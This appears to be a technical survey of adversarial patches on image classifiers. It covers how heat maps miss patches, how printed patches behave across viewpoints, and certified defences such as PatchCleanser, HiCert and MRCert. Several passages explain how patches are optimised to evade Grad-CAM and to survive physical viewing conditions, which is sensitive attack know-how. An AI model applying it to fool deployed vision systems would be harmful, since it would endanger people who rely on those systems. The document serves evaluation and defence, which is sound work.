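The researchers put a 64-by-64-pixel patch, covering 8.2% of the image, in a corner. They made one set of patches in the usual way. For another, they added a penalty to the search for any heat inside the patch. They then measured the share of the total heat for the target class that fell inside the patch:

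| Network | Patch | Target label reached | Heat inside the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Ordinary | 99.98% | 76.3% |
| VGG19 | With heat penalty | 77.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 100% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-34 | With heat penalty | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | Ordinary | 99.9% | 71.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | With heat penalty | 93.6% | 5.3% |

An uninformative map, with the same heat everywhere, would put 8.2% of its heat inside the patch. On all three networks, Grad-CAM highlighted the penalised patches no more than such a map would. The penalty made the patches less successful, but most still worked.

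Grad-CAM can also miss a patch that nobody tried to hide. On a network trained on 20 kinds of object, an ordinary universal patch for "bus" succeeded on 92.6% of images, but 0.0% of the map's heat fell inside the patch. For "plant", the figures were 98.7% and 1.1%.

A user who sees almost no Grad-CAM heat on the patch will look for the cause of the label change in the wrong place. Some heat elsewhere might still be justified, because Grad-CAM explains the new label's score and not the change of label. The traffic light produced "fly" only in combination with a bee, so heat on the bee would not be wrong. Each position in a late layer also responds to a wide area of the image, so a corner patch can affect positions far away from it.

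Grad-CAM also follows the score of only a single class, a weakness that *DiffGradCAM* (2025) discusses for maps of this type. If a patch lowers confidence in "banana" only by raising the score for "toaster", the map for "banana" may not show it. Examining the maps for both classes would help.

Occlusion maps did better, though not perfectly. Subramanya and colleagues slid a small black square over patched images and measured how much the target's score fell. The patch area held 80.4% of the importance for ordinary patches and 31.6% for patches with the heat penalty. The second figure is still almost four times the patch's share of the image area, although the researchers describe the patch as hidden here too.

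Casper, Li and colleagues found the same advantage for occlusion in a broader comparison. They trained networks to give a chosen wrong label whenever an image contained a certain patch, such as "bullfrog" for a smiley face. They ran 16 heat-map methods on 100 images containing these patches and compared each map with the patch's true position. Most methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which ignores the network. Only occlusion beat it consistently. The patches were all 64 pixels wide, and the researchers caution that occlusion has trouble with very small or large features and with combinations of features.

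Maps made from plain gradients are especially poor at finding patches on convolutional networks. Brown and colleagues describe their patch as "extremely salient" to a network, but Karmon and colleagues found that the gradients often pointed to other parts of the image. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* reports that a 16-by-16-pixel patch, covering 0.51% of the image, contained 0.55% of the total gradient for the wrong class on a ResNet-50, about what chance would give. On a transformer of similar size, it contained 2.21%. Gradients probably miss the patch because they measure the effect of a tiny change to each pixel, while the patch changes many pixels by a large amount at once.

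When an image has no patch, researchers often check a heat map by deletion. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes this as removing the regions that the map ranks highest, one after another, and measuring how fast confidence falls. This test has the same problem as plain squares. When Jain and colleagues ran a similar test on a ResNet-50, removing randomly chosen regions changed the label about as quickly as removing the regions the explanation marked as important.

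## Repeating the test from other viewpoints

Most of the tests so far use one photograph from one camera position. If the photographer steps to the side, a real sticker looks narrower, covers different pixels and reflects the light differently. The view of the object changes too, so the classifier's confidence may be different even without the sticker.

A flat patch loses detail in the image when it is seen from farther away or from the side. Its width in the image is roughly proportional to w × cos θ / d, where w is its actual width, d is its distance from the camera and θ is the viewing angle away from head-on. A square patch that is 50 pixels wide from 1 metre head-on is about 25 pixels wide at 60 degrees. From 3 metres at 60 degrees, it is about 8 pixels wide and 17 high, so about 140 pixels show a pattern that originally filled 2,500.

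In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions. From 10 feet head-on, a traffic-sign classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 80" with 98% confidence. From 15 degrees to the side, a move of about 80 centimetres, the label was "Stop" (75%). At 30 degrees it was "Speed Limit 80" again (77%).

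The stickers produced the target label at 12 of the 15 positions, and their success did not fall steadily as the angle increased. Small differences in framing may partly explain this uneven pattern. When the researchers cropped the photographs at random instead of by hand, the average success rate fell from 80% to 60%.

### A scene rebuilt in 3D

Photographing a patch from hundreds of positions is slow and has to be repeated for every new patch. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang instead photograph the scene without a patch and rebuild it on a computer. They use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs and adjusts them until images of the blobs match the photographs. The computer can then draw the scene from positions where nobody took a picture.

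The researchers optimise a patch on one image, the anchor view, then attach it to the object in the rebuilt scene by recolouring blobs on the object's surface and adding new ones on a plane fitted to that surface. Since only the anchor view shows what the patch should look like, a pattern floating in front of the object could match that view just as well. The method therefore keeps the new blobs close to the surface and penalises changes outside the patch in other views.

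With the patch fixed in place, the operational envelope is the set of viewing conditions under which it works:

E = {θ ∈ Θ : S(θ) = 1}

Here θ is one complete viewing condition, including the camera's position, direction and zoom. Θ is the set of all conditions considered, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise. In practice, the tester samples conditions and reports the success rate for each range of distances or angles. To study confidence, one could set S(θ) to 1 when the confidence drop exceeds a chosen limit.

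Like a vulnerability map, an envelope applies only to the patch tested, here on one object and one classifier.

### The check against printed patches

To check the renderings, Yuan and Zhang printed patches and stuck them on seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They took about 305 images per scene, estimated the camera position for each photograph of the patched object, and rendered the rebuilt scene from the same position. For comparison, they also warped the flat patch to match each viewpoint and pasted it onto a rendering of the clean scene. The classifier was a vision transformer, and they counted a success when it gave the target label.

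| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | 3D renderings | Flat paste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
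| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

The flat paste is least accurate in close views at 45 degrees or more, where it predicts success in 59.85% of cases but the printed patches almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang attribute this gap to the pasted patch keeping its head-on appearance, which a real patch loses when seen from the side. In all three head-on ranges, however, the flat paste underestimates how often the printed patches worked.

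The attacks were targeted, so a success rate near zero doesn't mean that the original label came back.

At angles of 45 degrees or more, the printed patches still succeeded 66.89% of the time from 1 to 3 metres away, slightly more often than head-on. The paper doesn't explain the contrast with the close views. A rate of 0.19% requires at least 500 photographs, so a few unlucky pictures can't be the reason, but two or three of the seven objects could have supplied most of those photographs. Each object had its own patch, so the check tested only seven patches across about 2,000 images.

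### What 99.30% agreement measures

The paper's headline result is 99.30% consistency between renderings and photographs, which it defines as

consistency = 1 − |success in renderings − success in photographs|

With the overall rates, this is 1 − |0.4596 − 0.4526|, or 0.993. The renderings overstate success in five of the eight ranges and understate it in three, so these errors offset each other in the overall rates. The average size of the error, with each range weighted equally, is 6.3 percentage points for the renderings and 19.0 for the flat paste, compared with gaps of only 0.7 and 6.5 points between the overall rates.

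Even within one range, the photographs and renderings can have the same average success rate but disagree about individual views. If their results were unrelated, with the same overall success rates, they would match at only about half of the camera positions, but the consistency would still be 99.30%. Such an extreme case is unlikely, since the breakdown shows that the renderings reproduce the failure in close, steep views. The paper reports only averages, but the paired images would allow a stricter measure, the share of positions at which both give the same result.

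Beyond 3 metres, the renderings are less accurate than the flat paste. In the head-on range, the renderings give 42.17% and the photographs give 24.70%, an error of 17 points, while the paste's error is 11 points. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the reconstruction or the estimated camera position matter more when the object covers few pixels. They base their main conclusions on near and medium distances.

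### Views that are difficult without a patch

Because awkward viewpoints cause failures even without a patch, *AdvScene* scores untargeted attacks by their attack gain:

attack gain = failure rate with the patch − failure rate without it

Suppose a tester renders 100 head-on views and 100 views from the side:

| Views | Wrong without patch | Wrong with patch | Attack gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 5 | 65 | 60 points |
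| From the side | 55 | 70 | 15 points |

Judged by failures with the patch, the side views look slightly more vulnerable, although the patch adds four times as many failures head-on.

*Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) measured how common these patch-free failures can be, using CO3D, a collection of videos that people filmed while walking around everyday objects. CLIP, an image-text model, labelled 79% of images correctly from ordinary viewpoints, 68% from unusual ones, and 48% from "accidental" ones, where the camera angle hides the object's shape. If a tester added a patch to the accidental views and counted every wrong label as a success, a patch with no effect would have a 52% success rate.

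A test repeated at different distances also needs pictures of the bare object at each distance, so that the tester can separate the effect of distance on recognition from its effect on the patch. In tests with life-size cut-outs of people, *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) found that a detector recognised them less well from farther away even with a random patch or none. By contrast, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that with an effective printed patch, the detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, rose from 60% to 85% between 0 and 9 metres as the patch lost its effect.

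Attack gain also has two weaknesses. It can't exceed the share of views that were correct without the patch, which is 45 points for the side views in the example. It also counts only the net increase in errors, so a gain of 15 could mean that the patch spoiled 20 correct side views and accidentally corrected 5 wrong ones. Eykholt and colleagues instead measured how often an attack overturned a correct prediction, counting only positions from which the classifier labelled the clean object correctly. By that rule, the patch in this example would have succeeded on 20 of 45 side views, or 44%.

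### The sweep over 59 scenes

Yuan and Zhang then rebuilt 59 scenes from CO3D and varied the virtual camera in nine ways, including turning it, circling the object, moving closer and zooming. They tried 91 values for each, with three noisy versions per value, giving 2,457 views per scene. The classifiers were a vision transformer and two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt.

Targeted patches worked best near the anchor view, and their success fell sharply as the camera moved away. Untargeted patches worked over a wider range, but their attack gain also declined. Rolling the camera had the least effect. The researchers attribute this to the patch keeping its size and its place on the object. Optimising the patches over rotations of up to 20 degrees may also have helped. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed from unfavourable distances and angles.

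The sweep changed one setting at a time, so it measured the envelope only along nine lines through the anchor view. A patch might still work when the camera moves either sideways or backwards, but fail when it does both. Testing every combination of the 91 values would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ views, so a more complete test would have to sample combinations at random.

The object's surroundings also mattered. When the researchers optimised a targeted patch in one scene and moved it to another object of the same kind, such as a different book, its success rate fell almost to the rate at which the classifier gave the target label without a patch. They optimised each patch from a single anchor view, so this result doesn't apply to universal patches.

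### Training the patch for other viewpoints

How far a patch works from its anchor view depends strongly on its training. Averaging over random transformations, the method behind the toaster sticker, widened the envelope only when the transformations were large enough:

| Training | Versions per step | Rotation | Shift | Scale | Success away from the anchor view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | none | none | none | Almost none |
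| Weak | 4 | up to 5° | up to 3 pixels | 0.95–1.05 | Slight |
| Strong | 8 | up to 20° | up to 12 pixels | 0.7–1.25 | Much wider range |
| Very strong | 16 | up to 30° | up to 18 pixels | 0.6–1.4 | No consistent further gain |

These settings also differed in the number of versions per step and in the strength of the colour changes and blur, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the range of movement. A separate experiment gives clearer evidence of the cause. Patches trained only on geometric changes, such as rotation, scaling and perspective, worked about as well across viewing angles as those trained on all the changes. Patches trained only on blur and noise, or only on reduced camera resolution, almost never worked.

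If a patch trained on one view fails from the side, that is weak evidence that the prediction is stable from the side. To learn whether any fixed sticker could change the label from several positions, a tester has to include those positions in the search for a patch.

### From pasted pixels to printed patches

The rebuilt scenes keep the original photographs' lighting, which can matter more than geometry. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) digitally added patches to 14,651 road signs in real street photographs, matching each sign's perspective, brightness and contrast. They chose the most realistic method using 44 pairs of photographs, with and without a printed patch. Leaving out the lighting adjustment raised the attack success rate by 23 points on one detector and 14 on another. Changing the geometry had a much smaller effect, perhaps because road signs usually face the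 traffic.

Hingun and colleagues also ran a simpler test, pasting patches onto standard drawings of signs. With a patch 10 inches square, the success rate against the detector Faster R-CNN was 73.1% in the simple test and 39.2% on the real signs. The simple test also failed to predict which types of sign were most vulnerable. (The 39.2% counts only signs that the detector had found without a patch. The share of all signs that it missed rose from 20.2% to 50.5%, an attack gain of about 30 points.)

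Fully physical tests can also be hard to compare with digital ones. For *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), 20 volunteers took 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches in public places. When each patch was tested on the detector it was made for, targeted success fell from 50% in digital tests to 17% in photographs for Faster R-CNN, and from 39% to 3% for RetinaNet. But the digital patches covered 5% to 25% of the image, while the printed ones typically covered about 2%. Among patches covering less than 10%, the printed ones succeeded more often against Faster R-CNN than the digital ones, at 15% compared with 7%. Much of the apparent loss from printing for Faster R-CNN must therefore come from the difference in size.

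The stronger attack in digital images can even become the weaker one when the patches are printed. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patches on a detector for cars in aerial images. In digital images, strips around the car lowered the detector's score by 85.51%, and a patch on the roof lowered it by 72.59%. When printed, the strips lowered the score by only 25% to 57%, and the roof patch lowered it by 66% to 80%.

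A successful digital test on one image shows that changing a small region is enough to change the label in that view. It doesn't give the success rate of a printed patch, and no fixed correction can convert one into the other, because in the seven-scene check the flat paste overstated success by 60 points in one range and understated it by 16 in another. If the label doesn't change, that result also applies only to that view, since the same object may be misclassified from another side without any patch. To test the object itself, the tester has to choose a set of camera positions and, at each one, photograph the object bare, with a plain card and with the printed patch. Woo and Lee warn that the light, camera and object shift slightly between photographs, so each position needs several shots.

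## Proving that no patch can change a prediction

A prediction is unstable if even one patch changes its label, so testing only some of the possible patches can't prove it stable. Even PatchMap, which Kimhi and colleagues call spatially exhaustive, contains only ten patterns. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 colour values with 256 possible levels each, which allows about 10¹⁸⁰⁶² patterns at every position.

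Researchers have wrongly concluded from failed attacks that a defence worked. Chiang and colleagues broke the smoothing defence described earlier. They also broke one that looked for a suspicious region in a heat map and painted over it, as McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) note in *Minority Reports Defense*. Neither defence came with a proof that no patch could change a prediction.

A certificate is a proof that no patch of a stated kind can change the label of a given image. Let A(x) be the set of all images that an attacker could make from the clean image x, and let g be the system that assigns the labels. A certificate for x means that

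g(x′) = g(x) for every x′ in A(x)

The proof covers only the attacks in A(x), so a certificate has to specify the size, shape and number of patches, and how far the pixels inside them may change. Most of the methods below assume one square patch up to a given size, anywhere in the image, with any pixel values. Their guarantees don't apply to larger patches.

### Masking a patch in an unknown place

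If a grey mask covers the whole patch, the masked copy of the patched image is identical to the masked copy of the clean image, so the classifier gives the same output for both. Since the patch's location is unknown, the system tries masks at many positions, chosen so that wherever a permitted patch is, at least one mask covers all of it.

McCoyd and colleagues used this idea to detect attacks. They considered patches of up to 5 by 5 pixels on 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits. They slid a 7-by-7 mask over each image one pixel at a time and classified each masked copy, which gives a 22-by-22 grid of predictions. Because the mask is two pixels wider and taller than the largest patch, it can cover the patch from three horizontal and three vertical positions, so the attacker cannot influence a 3-by-3 block of predictions.

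The system then checks every 3-by-3 block in the grid. A block votes for a class if its nine predictions agree, and otherwise abstains. The system returns a class if all the votes are for it, and raises an alarm if two classes receive votes. For example, if a patch changes most predictions from "1" to "2", the block that hides the patch should still vote for "1", and the conflicting votes set off the alarm.

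A clean image gets a certificate if every block votes for the same class and none abstains. Wherever the attacker puts the patch, at least one block keeps its vote. The attacker can either cause votes for another class, which sets off the alarm, or leave the original class as the only one with votes. The system is therefore guaranteed to detect a harmful patch, but an attacker can still set off the alarm on purpose.

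As described, the proof holds only for patches at least two pixels from every edge of the image. The 22-by-22 grid includes only masks that fit inside the frame, and just one of those fully covers a patch in the corner. Letting the masks extend past the frame would make the proof hold for patches anywhere in the image.

In their experiments, McCoyd and colleagues replaced the unanimous vote with a threshold on the block's average confidence, excluding its lowest value. On CIFAR-10 with 5-by-5 patches, one threshold gave 92.4% accuracy on clean images and certified 43.8% of images. A lower threshold raised the certified share to 77.6% but cut clean accuracy to 78.8%, because the defense flagged more clean images as attacks.

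### Two rounds of masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) recovers the correct label instead of only raising an alarm. It also uses fewer, larger masks. Along one axis, masks of width m placed s pixels apart cover any patch up to m − s + 1 pixels wide. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, the paper's formulas give masks 64 pixels wide at six positions per axis, or 36 masks.

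The system handles each image in three steps:

1. Apply each mask separately and classify the masked copies. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they don't, find the most common label. For each copy with a different label, add every mask in turn as a second mask. If the label survives all of these second masks, return it.
3. If no such label survives, return the most common label from the first round.

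A strip of nine pixels is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a toy classifier adds up the visible pixel values and gives the label "dog" if the sum is positive and "cat" if it isn't. Every pixel of the clean strip has the value 1. The attacker can change any two neighbouring pixels to values as low as −10, and sets pixels 4 and 5 to −10. The sum is now 7 − 20 = −13, so the classifier alone gives "cat". Four masks, each three pixels wide, are enough to cover any two neighbouring pixels:

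| Mask | Pixels hidden | Sum of visible pixels | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–3 | −16 | cat |
| B | 3–5 | 6 | dog |
| C | 5–7 | −5 | cat |
| D | 7–9 | −16 | cat |

Only the copy with mask B disagrees with the majority. In the second round, the sums are 4 with A added, 6 with B again, 4 with C and 3 with D. All four labels are "dog", so the system returns "dog".

To certify an image, the tester checks that the classifier gives the true label y to the clean image under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself:

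f(x ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂) = y for all masks m₁ and m₂

Here f is the plain classifier, and each mask is an array with 0 at the hidden pixels and 1 elsewhere. The clean strip passes because any two masks leave at least three of the strip's 1s visible.

This condition is sufficient because the system can return a label in only three ways, and none of them can produce a wrong one. Take any patched version of the image, and let m be a mask that hides the patch. In the first round, the masked copies can't all get the same wrong label, because the copy with mask m gets the true one. In the second round, a wrong label can't stay the same under every second mask, because adding m hides the patch and brings back the true label. The system also can't fall back on a wrong majority label. If the majority were wrong, the true label would be in the minority under m and would stay the same under every second mask,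 so the system would already have returned it.

With 36 masks, the check requires 666 different masked copies of each image. Xiang and colleagues used a vision transformer on ImageNet and certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier method. Clean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the same network without the defence. Against a patch covering a quarter of the image, they certified 20.5% of images.

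The share of images that can be certified depends heavily on the permitted shape and number of patches. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% against one square covering 1% of the image, but only 49.8% against any rectangle of up to that area. They certified 63.2% against one 2% square, but only 45.8% against two 1% squares, which cover the same total area.

### What the certificate leaves open

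A PatchCleanser certificate applies to the whole system, including the masks. Without the masks, the toy classifier labelled the patched strip "cat" even though the clean strip had a certificate. So a certificate for an ImageNet photograph doesn't show that the transformer alone would withstand a patch on it.

The check also needs the true label. Xiang and colleagues run it on labelled test images to estimate how often the system would withstand an attack, and say that they don't aim to provide guarantees for individual images in deployment. A tester without the true label could use the predicted one instead. Passing the check would then prove that no patch can change the prediction for that clean image, but the prediction could still be wrong.

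Nor does the certificate limit the drop in confidence, because the check looks only at which class ranks first. A classifier could give "dog" 95% on the clean image and 30% on some masked copies and still pass, as long as no other class got more than 30%. (The certified calibration methods described earlier do limit changes in confidence, but not for patches.)

Voting defences classify many small pieces of an image separately and return the label with the most votes. If a patch overlaps at most Δ pieces, it can move at most Δ votes from the leading class to another, so a lead of more than 2Δ is safe. This also guarantees the leading class a minimum number of votes, which is closer to a guarantee about confidence. For example, if an image has 200 pieces and a patch can touch 30 of them, a class that leads by 140 votes to 50 will still win with at least 110 votes.

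In *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) use votes to prove that the true label stays among the k highest-ranked labels. PatchCleanser's proof can't be extended this way because it requires the true label to rank first for every masked copy. Their method certified up to 57.3% of images against patches 96 pixels wide, a size at which *PatchGuard* certified none.

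### Images with inconsistent masked copies

Earlier mask-based detection methods could certify an image only if the classifier labeled every masked copy correctly. Images that the classifier gets wrong almost never meet this condition. Zhou and colleagues found that only one of 8,751 misclassified ImageNet images did. Their detection method, HiCert (December 2025), can certify many of the others.

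HiCert accepts wrong labels on masked copies of the clean image if the classifier's confidence in each of them is below a threshold τ. To compensate, it uses a stricter alarm, which goes off if any masked copy of a received image has a different label from the image itself, or has the same label with confidence below τ.

Suppose a patch on a certified image produces a wrong label. One of the masks hides the patch, so that masked copy is identical to the one made from the clean image. If the copy's label is correct, it differs from the attacker's label and sets off the alarm. If the copy's label is wrong, its confidence must be below τ, which also sets off the alarm, even if the two labels match.

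The table compares HiCert at τ = 0.8 with the earlier condition, using 32-pixel patches on ImageNet. The classifier's clean accuracy was 82.5%.

| Result on clean images | Earlier condition | HiCert |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and certified, share of all images | 69.3% | 82.0% |
| Wrong but certified, share of all images | 0.0% | 11.9% |
| False alarms, share of correctly labelled images | 16.0% | 48.6% |
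| Correct, certified and no alarm, share of all images | 69.3% | 42.4% |

HiCert certifies more images but raises an alarm on nearly half of the clean images that the classifier gets right. At τ = 1, it would certify every image but also raise an alarm on every one. The last row matters most to someone who wants to use the labels without checking them by hand, and HiCert does worse there. However, labels that pass without an alarm are more often correct under HiCert (97.5% compared with 91.3%).

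A missing certificate doesn't prove that an image is vulnerable. When Zhou and colleagues ran real attacks with 32-pixel patches, the attacks succeeded on almost all the ImageNet images that failed the earlier condition, but on only somewhat more than a quarter of such images in a set of traffic signs.

### An image that may already have a patch

HiCert's certificates are for clean, labelled images, but a system in use receives images that someone may already have patched. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that PatchCleanser's check can't certify such an image if the patch has changed the plain classifier's label. Suppose a patch changes the label of a certified image from "dog" to "cat". The classifier still labels the copy that hides the patch "dog", so the masked copies can't all be labelled "cat", and the check fails. PatchCleanser would still return "dog", but the user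 would have no proof that the answer was safe.

MRCert (October 2026) instead proves that the system gives the same label to every image that differs from the received one by a single patch. The clean original is one of those images, because it differs from the received image only where the patch is, so the system would have given it the same label.

Some of the other images in that set contain two patches, the real one and a hypothetical second one, so the proof needs more masks. To certify a patched image x̂, the system has to find a first mask m₁ after which no three further masks change the label:

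f(x̂ ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂ ⊙ m₃ ⊙ m₄) = f(x̂ ⊙ m₁) for all m₂, m₃ and m₄

For an image whose label doesn't change under any pair of masks, the system needs to check only combinations of three.

Zhou and colleagues tested MRCert by attacking 500 ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches. MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the patched images that fooled the plain classifier. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certified none of them. With 32-pixel patches, MRCert's share was 24.8%.

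The stricter proof makes clean images harder to certify. Against 16-pixel patches, MRCert certified 57.8% of clean ImageNet images and PatchCURE certified 63.5%. Against 32-pixel patches, the figures were 39.5% and 53.4%. The guarantee assumes that the received image is either clean or has one patch of at most the stated size. Even then, it only means that the label matches the one the system would give the clean original, so MRCert can certify a wrong label if the system would have misclassified that original.

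### Verifying the classifier itself

Another approach is to prove that the plain classifier is stable, without adding masks or votes. Chiang and colleagues did this by calculating the range of values that each layer of a network could produce under any patch. McCoyd and colleagues report that the method certified 30.3% of CIFAR-10 images against 5-by-5 patches, with a clean accuracy of only 47.8%. Xiang and colleagues say the method is computationally infeasible on ImageNet.

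Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, treat the problem as a search for the worst permitted change. They divide the image into fixed groups of four pixels and let the attacker change k groups, usually one. The size of the change in a group, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, may be at most ε. The verifier then looks for the largest possible value of

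score of a chosen wrong class − score of the true class

If this maximum is zero or less, no permitted change can make the wrong class overtake the true one. Calculating it exactly takes too long, because the solver has to consider every choice of groups and every combination of active and inactive units in the network. Nakagawa and colleagues therefore simplify the description of the network and replace the choice of groups with a limit on the total change:

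Σ_g ‖x′_g − x_g‖ ≤ kε

Here x_g contains the pixels of group g, and ‖ ‖ is the size of the change. With k = 1 and ε = 0.1, the attacker could use the whole 0.1 in one group or 0.05 in each of two. The second option breaks the original rules, but the proof still covers every attack that follows them. A successful proof therefore remains valid, but a proof may fail because of an attack that the original rules don't permit.

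Nakagawa and colleagues tested four small networks on 100 MNIST digits each, with k = 1. The table gives the share of digits verified against one chosen wrong class:

| Hidden layers | Training | ε | Group-Lasso | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 units | Normal | 0.02 | 86% | 80% |
| 2 layers of 20 units | On attacked images | 0.10 | 91% | 70% |
| 3 layers of 100 units | Normal | 0.02 | 69% | 84% |
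| 3 layers of 100 units | On attacked images | 0.30 | 69% | 4% |

The gain from 70% to 91% is partly due to an easier task, because the earlier methods allow changes across the whole image and so have to rule out more attacks. A network that withstands changes across the whole image must also withstand changes of the same size in one group, so at least 84% of the digits in the third row should be verifiable. The new method verified only 69%, so its simplifications lost at least 15 points.

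The permitted changes are also much smaller than those a real patch can make. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.10 lets all four pixels in a group change by only 0.05 each, whereas a sticker can turn them from black to white. The fixed groups leave out some patch positions too. If the groups are two-by-two squares, a patch of the same size shifted diagonally by one pixel overlaps four of them, so a proof for one group doesn't cover it. Nakagawa and colleagues acknowledge that fixed groups may not match real patches, and leave larger images and modern networks to future work.

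Unlike the mask-based certificates, this method limits how far the scores can move. Among digits that only Group-Lasso verified, the true class's score remained above the chosen wrong class's score by at least 1.69 on average. If the same limit held against all nine wrong digits, confidence in the true class could not fall below 1 / (1 + 9 × exp(−1.69)), or about 38%.

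## Whether stable predictions are more often correct

A certificate or a failed patch search shows at most that a label is stable, not that it is right. Treating stability as a sign of correctness takes a further argument:

1. A correct prediction usually rests on ample evidence, meaning that several parts of the picture support the label.
2. Ample evidence survives a local disturbance, because a small patch affects only some of those parts.
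3. Correct predictions should therefore usually be stable, and a prediction that a small patch overturns deserves less trust.

The first two steps don't cover wrong predictions, which could be just as stable as correct ones. The conclusion follows only if patches overturn wrong predictions more often than correct ones. Suppose 80 of 100 predictions are correct, and a patch overturns 20% of the correct ones (16) and 60% of the wrong ones (12). Of the 28 overturned predictions, 57% had been correct, compared with 89% of the other 72. If the patch overturned 20% of both groups, both figures would be 80%, and the test would not help distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones.

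Experiments with cropped images give some support to the idea that some images contain far more evidence than a classifier needs. *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (2020) measured a classifier's confidence on crops of different sizes. In 3,492 of 5,000 images, confidence fell by more than 0.5 between one crop size and the next, and the size at which it fell varied from image to image. The classifier may be highly confident both when an image has evidence to spare and when it has barely enough, but a patch test might distinguish the two cases.

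The second step holds fairly well when the disturbance only hides part of the image. When McCoyd and colleagues slid their mask over handwritten digits, most clean images kept the correct label at almost every position, and only a few had large clusters of wrong labels. The step is much weaker for an optimised patch, which also adds evidence for another class, as the toaster sticker did.

### Four combinations

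Zhou and colleagues' ImageNet results for mask-based detection show how often stability and correctness go together. The accuracy and alarm rates for the older, label-only version of the method imply this breakdown of clean images:

| | Same label under every mask | Label changes under some mask |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 69.3% | 13.2% |
| Wrong prediction | 6.6% | 10.9% |

With plain masks, about 91% of the stable predictions were correct, compared with 55% of the unstable ones. Stability therefore indicated correctness on average, but most unstable predictions were still correct, and 38% of the wrong predictions were stable. The figures also don't show whether stability helps predict correctness once the classifier's confidence is known. Confident predictions are more likely to be correct and also harder to change, so the masks may only be separating confident predictions from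 less confident ones.

*Interactive Classification for Deep Learning Interpretation* (2018) gives examples of both stable and unstable correct predictions. It describes a tool that removes objects from a photograph and fills in the gaps. A picture of a baseball player kept its correct label after users removed the ball, glove and base. A picture of boats at a dock changed from "dock" to "ocean liner" when they removed the masts.

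In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) trained a cat-and-dog classifier without any pictures of black cats. It learned to treat light colours as a sign of a cat, and it labelled one dog "cat", apparently because of a pale hand in the picture. This wrong prediction was unstable, since a slight change to the pixels changed the label to "dog".

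A classifier that has learned to associate white fur with cats might label a white dog that fills the frame as a cat. A small grey square would hide only a little of the fur, so the label would probably stay the same wherever the square was placed. Any misleading feature that is spread across the picture, such as a colour or a background, can produce a stable error of this kind.

To look for errors that come from the background, *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) suggests hiding the object and checking whether the surroundings alone still produce its class. The mask itself can interfere with this check. In one example, after a generative model removed the spider from a picture of a web, the network labelled the background regions "spider web". When the researchers added a mask where the spider had been, some of those regions switched to "garden spider".

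### Evidence from flips and faint changes

Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, tested whether wrong predictions change more when someone flips, shifts or slightly enlarges the image. They compared the confidences for an image x with those for its altered copy t(x), using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σₖ conf(k, x) × log[ conf(k, x) / conf(k, t(x)) ]

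D is zero if all the confidences stay the same. If a two-class classifier gives 0.9 and 0.1 for the original and 0.6 and 0.4 for the mirror image, D is 0.23. The method flags a prediction as a likely error if D exceeds a chosen limit, and it doesn't need the true label.

The table compares this score with plain confidence. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. STL-10 is a set of photographs in ten classes.

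| Signal | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.806 | 0.834 | 0.842 |
| Change under a flip | 0.814 | 0.835 | 0.852 |
| Learned detector, several alterations | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

Wrong predictions changed more, but the flip was hardly better than confidence at finding them. On two networks also trained on attacked images, it was worse (0.801 compared with 0.813, and 0.825 compared with 0.842). The learned detector did better on every network, but its input included the scores for the unaltered image, so some of its gain may come from using those scores better and not from stability. A detector trained on those scores alone would have shown how much.

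Bahat and colleagues also found that flips were much better at detecting attacks than ordinary mistakes. A method that detects attacked images almost perfectly may therefore be mediocre at detecting a classifier's ordinary mistakes.

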